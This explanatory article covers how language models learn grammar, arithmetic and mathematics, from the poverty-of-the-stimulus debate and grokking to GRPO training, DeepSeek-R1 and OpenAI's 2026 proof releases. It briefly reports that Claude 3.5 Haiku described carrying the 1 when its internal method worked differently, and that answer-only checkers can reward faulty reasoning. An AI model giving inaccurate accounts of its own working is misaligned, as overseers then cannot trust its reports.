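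This complicates the simple version of each side's case. The gains from grammatical links suggest that built-in structure can help with the constructions Chomsky's followers cite. But those links came from a parser that had already learned English grammar, and a newborn has nothing like that. The researchers also tested only one version of each bias, and another might work better.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

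The strongest claim against Chomsky is the title of Steven Piantadosi's 2023 paper, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Bazin and colleagues also count a 2025 paper by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald among those claiming that language models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. If the argument is that a general-purpose learner could not acquire grammar from text or speech alone, one counterexample would defeat it. Large language models handle grammar very well, and nobody programmed them with the principles of English.

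These models have read billions of words, but Chomsky's argument is about what a learner can do with a child's evidence, so only models trained on a similar amount can provide a counterexample. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested such models in 2024 on two rare kinds of question. In the first kind, such as "Which article did you file without reading?", the article is the object of both "file" and "reading". The sentence becomes unacceptable if "file" has its own object, as in "Which article did you file the report without reading?" In the second kind, "and" joins the two verbs that share an object, as in "Which article did you file and read?"

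Bazin and colleagues report that the models trained on about 10 million words of CHILDES did barely better than chance on these questions. Desai and Nair report that performance improved when Lan and colleagues added examples of the constructions to the training text. This suggests that the networks can learn the patterns but that ordinary conversation with children does not contain enough evidence for them, which is close to what the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument predicts for a learner without inborn linguistic biases.

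Desai and Nair similarly argue, based on their work on questions with gaps, that human learners need biases specific to language as well as general statistical learning. Their model's internal representation of these questions became strong only after about 50 million tokens, but children are sensitive to such questions by around 18 months.

Bazin and colleagues describe a test of whether models prefer rules about grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", or superficial rules, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Most entries in the first BabyLM competition favoured the superficial rules, and the winner of the 100-million-word track only weakly preferred the grammatical ones. A learner with a strong preference for grammatical rules would need less evidence to reject a superficial rule like "move the first auxiliary".

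In their September 2026 retrospective, Bazin and colleagues conclude that small language models have neither refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor proved that inborn grammar is necessary. The failure of a few kinds of neural network is weak evidence that every general-purpose learner would fail. Yang and colleagues' results leave open two explanations for the gap between children and models. Children may be using information in speech that current models miss, or they may have some advantage beyond statistical learning.

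### Is the comparison with children fair?

Some features of these experiments make the task easier for models than for children. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words, while a child normally hears a sentence once. The organisers of the early competitions argued that people can keep learning from their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this, and that it assumes a lot about how children learn grammar. Limiting models to ten passes reduces their advantage but does not remove it.

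Models also learn from text that young children would never come across. GPT-BERT's winning training mix contained only about 19% transcribed speech and 10% speech from conversations with children. Some training text also comes from other language models. Yang and colleagues' 10-million-word collection includes a million words of TinyStories, short tales written by AI, and Edman and Fraser used a model to rewrite their training text. The models that wrote this material had learned from far more text, so their regular, simple sentences may pass on some of the benefit. Written words also come with spaces between them, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

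It is less clear whether models learn grammar better from speech or from writing. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score. In PoSH-Bench, transformers trained on Wikipedia scored higher on yes/no questions at every training-set size. Transformers trained on the mixture of speech and simple writing scored higher on "wanna" at every size, and on binding at every size except 30 million words. The "wanna" result is unsurprising, since the word appears in only 0.011% of the Wikipedia sentences. Bazin and colleagues argue that if these models learned as children do, making their input more like a child's should have a clearer effect.

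Most of the highest BLiMP scores come from masked models, which can use later words in the sentence. Children have to understand speech as it arrives and produce sentences of their own, so Bazin and colleagues consider next-word predictors a more natural comparison with children.

BabyLM now also checks whether models learn words in a similar order to children. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the official evaluation tracks how well a model predicts each word during training and compares this with data on children's vocabulary. The official GPT-2 baseline correlated negatively with the children's data, and one of the models in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* showed no reliable correlation. A model can therefore improve at grammar without learning words in the order children do.

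Children have some advantages over models trained only on text. They can see what people are talking about, follow a parent's gaze and get a response when they speak. Blind children also learn language, so sight cannot be essential. BabyLM entries trained on images as well as text did not beat the organisers' baselines, and entries that learned by interacting with another model did no better than those trained on text alone. But a captioned photograph provides much less than an experience shared with another person, and feedback from another language model leaves out most of what a parent provides. These results therefore leave open how much children gain from seeing, acting and talking with other people.

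## How models learn arithmetic and mathematical reasoning from text

Mathematics is much rarer in ordinary writing than common grammatical patterns, and a single wrong digit makes an answer wrong. How much text a model needs to learn mathematics also depends on what counts as knowing it.

### Recalling, calculating and proving

A model can complete "7 × 8 =" by recalling a fact that appears all over the web. It can also follow a procedure, such as adding column by column, which works on numbers it has never seen. Proving a statement is a different ability, because it requires showing that the statement holds in every case. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even because (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) = 2(m + n + 1). A model could add a million pairs of odd numbers correctly without being able to give this proof.

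A correct answer to a short sum doesn't show whether the model recalled it or calculated it. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so a model that reads trillions of tokens has probably seen 36 + 59 = 95 many times. For eight-digit numbers, there are about 8 quadrillion possible sums. If a training set of 15 trillion tokens contained nothing else, at ten tokens per sum, it would cover about 0.02% of them. A model that reliably adds eight-digit numbers must therefore have a procedure, and the procedure has to cope with sums like this one:

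47,382,915 + 26,417,088 = 73,800,003

The last column adds up to 13, so you carry a 1 to the left. Each of the next four columns adds up to 9, so the carry continues through all of them and changes the third digit of the answer. If the first number ended in 1 instead of 5, nothing would carry and the answer would be 73,799,999. The third digit therefore depends on the last digits of the two numbers, but a language model writes from left to right and has to produce the third digit before the last one.

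### Grokking

The best-understood case of a network switching from recalling answers to following a procedure involves a much smaller problem. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the network trained on 30% of them.

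The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the 70% of pairs it had not seen, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes over the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

The network's new method treats each number as a position on a dial. A 12-hour clock shows how it works. To add 8 and 6:

1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6.
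2. It combines these using two rules of trigonometry. The rule cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b gives 0.5, and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b gives 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 60 degrees. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

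With one dial, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network uses several dials with different step sizes. On a dial where each hour is 150 degrees, the neighbours score −0.87. Adding these scores to those from the first dial gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five dials. Removing these reduced accuracy to chance, while removing everything at other frequencies slightly improved the network's performance.

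The sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs came from a gradual change in the network. The dials formed while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy jumped only as those answers faded. They faded because of weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters. Without a penalty of this kind, the networks did not grok.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while the generalising one needs the same weight however many examples it covers. Training penalises weight, so with enough examples it favours the generalising circuit. About 3,800 examples were enough in this case, but all of them were correct and followed the same rule, which is rarely true of web text.

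Networks can learn multiplication in a similar way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime number does so by turning multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so each number from 1 to 6 has its own exponent from 0 to 5. Multiplying 6 by 5 then means adding their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8. Because the powers repeat every six steps, an exponent of 8 is equivalent to 2, and the answer is 3² = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. Earlier analyses had looked for dials that follow the ordinary order of the numbers, which made the method look much more complicated than it is.

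### Addition in models trained on ordinary text

The training text of a general language model contains sums scattered among prices, recipes and football results. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, nevertheless found dials in three such models. They first tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Inside the models, the activity for each number reflected its position on a straight line and on four dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A dial combined with a line makes a spiral, or helix.

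GPT-J has 28 layers, or successive stages of processing. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the final position in the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into a prediction.

To check that the model uses these helices, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's activity for that number with the helix for the original one. This raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.21 on their scale, compared with 8.34 when they copied all of the original activity. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, so the idea that these models use the trigonometric rules remains a hypothesis.

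Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J, a Pythia model and two Llama models. They examined single neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer, and found that most of the important ones respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron works out the answer, but together they raise the score of 158 the most.

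Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of partial rules. In Llama 3 8B, they matched 91% of the most important neurons to recognisable patterns. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. When the model got a sum wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant neurons, but together they did not raise the right answer's score enough.

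Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is in the nineties and the other works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The company cautions that its research method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

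These accounts have a lot in common. A neuron that responds to even numbers tracks a dial with two positions, and one that responds to a last digit tracks a dial with ten. On a dial with 100 positions, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On a dial with ten positions they are 36 degrees apart, which is far enough to identify the last digit. The rough and exact paths in Claude may therefore be dials of different sizes, although nobody has shown this directly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides some support, finding that relatively few neurons in Llama take part in addition and that they fall into groups according to the dial they track.

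Researchers still disagree about how general the method is. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues argue that dials are only part of a collection of rules. In Pythia, those rules developed gradually from early in training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. The helix also accounts less well for some other operations, such as multiplying by 1.5.

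But the method carries over to tasks that do not look like sums. *A geometric calculator*, an article by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, describes how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* located dials using ordinary sums and then altered those dials during questions of this kind, and the model's answers changed accordingly. Unrelated rules for written sums would be unlikely to work this way, so the models probably have a reusable method made of imprecise parts.

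### How numbers become tokens

Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, used only numbers that fit in one token. Llama 3.1 has a token for every number from 0 to 999, while GPT-J has an unbroken run only up to 361. When each number is a single token, a model can produce a short answer in one step, but it has to learn from text how hundreds of tokens relate to one another. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it has only ten number tokens to learn, and each is common. However, it has to handle carries even in two-digit sums.

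Tokens of up to three digits complicate addition when the numbers have different lengths. Software that groups digits from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 into 890 and 12. The tokens 123 and 890 then stand for 1,230,000 and 89,000, so the model can't simply add them. Writing the numbers with commas, as 1,234,567 and 89,012, lines up the groups by place value.

The way software splits numbers can also change the method a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that the splitting determined whether dials formed in models trained on addition from scratch. When each number was a single token, several methods worked, and the result also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to models that process numbers one digit at a time.

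Models handle the carries in long sums imperfectly. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that they look only one digit ahead to decide whether a carry is coming. This usually works with two numbers, because the next column determines the carry unless its digits add up to exactly 9, as one pair of digits in ten does. In the eight-digit sum above, the column after the third digit adds up to 9, so looking one digit ahead isn't enough to determine the carry. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and the next column leaves it uncertain about twice as often. The paper found that the shortcut breaks down when models add several numbers.

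*The Shape of Addition* (2026) also traces wrong digits mainly to carrying errors. It assumes that a model adds each column correctly, so a digit one too low means the model missed a carry, and a digit one too high means it added a carry that wasn't there.

Transformers can learn to add long numbers accurately. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and worked out its method. They then copied its parameters into a larger model and trained that model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model used the copied circuits for both operations. General-purpose language models probably learn a shortcut instead because long sums are rare in ordinary text, so a method that usually works leaves little error for training to correct.

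A model can also avoid the problem by writing out its working. If it adds column by column from the right, it writes down each carry before needing it. It must first have learned what such working looks like, which it can do from pretraining text.

### Where mathematical procedures come from

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the source of this knowledge. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' pretraining text. They estimated how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for more in training, because retraining a model without each document in turn would have taken far too much computation.

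For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line, they showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or computer code, but usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to be influential for problems of that kind with different numbers.

A clear explanation of slopes can therefore help with any number of problems, much as a rule of grammar covers any number of sentences. The evidence is indirect, since the estimates are approximate, the sample is a small part of the models' training data, and the problems were easy. But it suggests that a model needs good explanations of each procedure more than it needs a huge number of solved examples.

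Developers therefore search the web for pages that contain mathematics. OpenWebMath, which Keiran Paster and colleagues published in 2023, has 14.7 billion tokens from 6.3 million pages, including forum discussions, teaching material and blogs. In the same year, Zhangir Azerbayev, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues combined it with scientific papers and mathematical code, including formal proofs written in languages that let a program check every step. They used the resulting 55-billion-token collection to continue pretraining Code Llama, a model for programming.

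The smaller of the resulting models, Llemma 7B, solved 36.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 10.5% for Code Llama 7B. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the score rose from 4.5% to 18.0%. Both tests check only the final answer, so they show little about whether a model can write a valid proof.

Later collections are larger, but still small next to the rest of a training set. MegaMath-Web-Pro, which Kim and colleagues used, has 73 billion tokens, or about half a percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Even that may be more than a model needs. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and repeatedly on 4 billion of those tokens, then averaged the models' predictions. Together, the models did better than a single model trained on all 73 billion in the usual way.

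The way a text presents mathematics also affects how well a model learns it. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, compared a model trained on educational web pages with one trained only on pages that another language model had rewritten as mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They measured each model's loss on correct answers to mathematics problems in bits per byte, where lower is better. Training on the rewritten text reduced the loss from 1.33 to 0.80. Some of the gain probably came from the rewriting model, which had trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and could add knowledge that the original pages lacked.

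### Testing models on altered problems

Copies of test problems circulate on the web, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a test designed to detect this. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and scores varied from one set of versions to another. Some of this variation is due to chance, since a model that is right 90% of the time could easily score 87% or 93% on a set of 100 questions.

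Adding an irrelevant detail had a larger effect. When asked how many kiwis someone had picked, some models subtracted five because the question mentioned that five were smaller than average. On questions like this, the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell by about 65 points, while that of o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, fell by about 17. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. That concern was reasonable for the weaker models, but changing only the numbers in a question had little effect on the strongest ones.

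By 2025, GSM8K was too easy to show differences between the best models. Joshua Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected its faulty questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then got only 2 of about 1,200 questions wrong. Their version keeps most of the published questions, so unlike GSM-Symbolic, it does not rule out memorised answers. But reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since helped models solve research problems that had no published answer to memorise, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to current models.

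## How models improve at mathematics by practising on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lets a model learn mathematics from its own solutions as well as from text people wrote. People still supply most of the problems, but a problem and its answer are much shorter than a good explanation, and the model can attempt each problem many times.

### How practice produces training text

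The training repeats five steps:

1. Software gives the model a batch of problems, such as competition questions with known answers.
2. The model writes several complete attempts at each problem. It chooses each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. A program checks each attempt. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the code on test cases.
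4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.
5. The slightly changed model moves on to the next batch.

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes practising on problems with checkable answers as a way of generating training data. Developers use computing power to find good solutions, then train the model to predict them, much as it learned to predict web pages.

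The checker usually tests only the final answer, so an attempt can earn a reward for faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Every token in an attempt also gets the same credit, including tokens in mistaken steps.

### The GRPO rule

A success on a problem the model nearly always solves should change it less than a success on one it usually fails. A common way to arrange this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

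advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for each success and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. Training weights each attempt by its advantage, so the successful attempts become more probable and the failed ones less probable.

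| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for each attempt. The standard deviation is also zero, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the formula includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. All the advantages are therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

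This makes very hard problems inefficient to practise on. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success 85% of the time. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) also notes that most attempts at hard problems earn no reward, so the group gives little guidance. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

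An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and computing power that the second model would need. Both methods limit how far a single update can change the model. GRPO also adds a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

### What DeepSeek-R1 achieved

DeepSeek described its use of GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It did not show the model any worked demonstrations first, but rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

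In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, making about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%.

During training, the model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when going back over its work. DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the required format, so this behaviour developed because it led to more correct answers.

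The mathematics set for this training had about 26,000 questions averaging 122 tokens each, or 3.2 million tokens, which is less than a four-millionth of the pretraining text. But pretraining also contributed to the model's mathematical ability. DeepSeek says the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which enabled the base model to produce plausible attempts. Some of the web pages in it also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of its reasoning indirectly from other AI systems.

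R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same examination, so the additions made little difference to its mathematical ability.

### Does practice add ability or bring out what is already there?

A base model that scores 15.6% on single attempts might solve many more of the problems given enough tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

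Yue and colleagues compared base models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. They found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images.

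An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 5% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

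Lucky guesses over hundreds of tries could also produce this result, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school word problems that each model had solved. The base model had solved 25 of them and had written at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. It had done the same for five of six hard AIME questions, leaving out one unclear case. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions from a stronger one, did raise scores at every number of attempts.

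Their results come from particular training runs, and they left open whether much larger ones would surpass the base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that other researchers have replied that models can find solutions the base model did not have, given unfamiliar kinds of problem and enough training time. The review calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely on problems just beyond what the base model can do.

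Training longer on the same problems does not seem to be enough to keep a model improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, while its score with 256 attempts per problem fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

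They argue that the drop comes from practising on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it would very probably solve it at least once in 256. Further practice can't improve that result, but it makes the model favour a narrower set of solutions, which can make it fail on other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise found, in tests on one family of models, that a trained model can fail on problems the base model sometimes solved.

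Chen and colleagues also found gains that did not show in the overall score. Some problems that the base model failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. The gains are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

In a second experiment, they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model would learn nothing from these problems under GRPO, so they used a different rule that makes every failed attempt less likely. This pushes the model towards solutions it has not tried. On difficult tests, the trained model scored higher than the base model when each was given 256 attempts per problem.

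They then developed a method that puts most of the weight on these unsolved problems. On the 2025 AIME, it raised the score with 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gain is three problems. On the other three tests, the new method matched the base model or beat it by at most half a point.

For small models trained in the usual way, most of the improvement comes from using skills learned in pretraining more reliably. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this with its finding that reinforcement learning changed which answers models produced, but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic.

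Greater reliability can nevertheless let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model never corrects itself, it will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, and someone testing the model with 256 attempts would probably conclude that it can't solve the problem. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to 99% per step, the model will succeed about 37% of the time without having learned a new kind of step.

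Models may also learn to combine skills they previously used separately. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that observed this, but says it is unclear how far models can learn completely new skills. It also cites theoretical work in which reinforcement learning often succeeds only if the base model already has some chance of producing good answers. Practice therefore reduces the need for worked solutions but still depends on pretraining to make the first successes possible.

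### The cost in attempts and computing power

*The data black hole at the center of AI* says that GRPO has a model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student may do a textbook exercise once or twice. The number varies between published experiments. Chen and colleagues' model attempted each problem eight times per pass through the problems for 20 passes, or 160 times in all, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question per pass for about 1.6 passes, or roughly 26.

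The model also learns little from each attempt. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less when the outcome is more predictable, with 0.81 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.08 if it succeeds 1% of the time. A 10,000-token attempt therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token.

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. A loss of 1.94, the predicted value for Chinchilla, is equivalent to 2.8 bits per token, or 28,000 bits over 10,000 tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model a thousandth to a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

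The difference in useful information is probably smaller, because many of the bits in ordinary text concern details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, whereas the single bit from a checker shows whether the solution worked. A fixed disadvantage would also make training more expensive without making its returns shrink any faster. Returns would shrink faster only if the information per token kept falling, as it does when attempts get longer.

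Ord finds poor returns to reinforcement learning in the published results of OpenAI's reasoning models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he calculates that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much computing power to match the gain from using 100 times as much when the model answers questions. He argues that early progress was fast because developers started with very little reinforcement learning, and that further increases on that scale will soon be impractical. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

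### From competition problems to open research questions

Models have improved quickly on FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems with definite answers from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best model had scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since scored 97.6%.

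The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI published a corrected Tier 4 set in June 2026, with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the corrections explain only part of the rise.

Open questions are harder to assess because nobody has an answer to compare with. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was wrong. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed,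 which was useful to mathematicians, but it had not produced new proofs.

A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published proofs from an unreleased model in 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science. These figures don't show the model's success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

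Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. If the Lean version passes, its conclusion follows from its formal assumptions. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. They also have to judge whether the result matters, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes.

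OpenAI withdrew three of the unchecked manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. According to Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification (cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

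Some of the papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. A proof like this may be correct but do little to help people understand the subject.

If even a small share of the results hold up, the model has produced proofs that were not in its training text, at least for questions that were truly open. Human writing would then not set the upper limit on its mathematics. It is harder to say how much of this comes from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has not named the model. The origin of the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is also disputed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI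 used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

### Does the improvement carry over to work without a checker?

DeepSeek tested its model before and after a round of reinforcement learning that mainly used problems with checkable answers. The results give some evidence of what carries over from this training to other tasks.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 |
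| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Answers to general requests | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard | Answers to harder requests | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The gains were largest in mathematics and on questions with definite answers. Training had included programming problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, so the improvements in programming and on MMLU-Pro are not clear cases of transfer. The SimpleQA gain may not be transfer either, because reinforcement learning mostly restored a score that had fallen. R1-Zero had scored 30.3 on that test before DeepSeek added readable examples, which lowered the score. On the two tests of general requests, where another model judges the answers,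 one score rose and the other fell.

Those two scores improved much more in the final stage of training, when DeepSeek also rewarded answers that a separate model rated as helpful. AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, while the AIME score rose by less than two points. So a model can get better at mathematics without getting much better at writing or giving advice.

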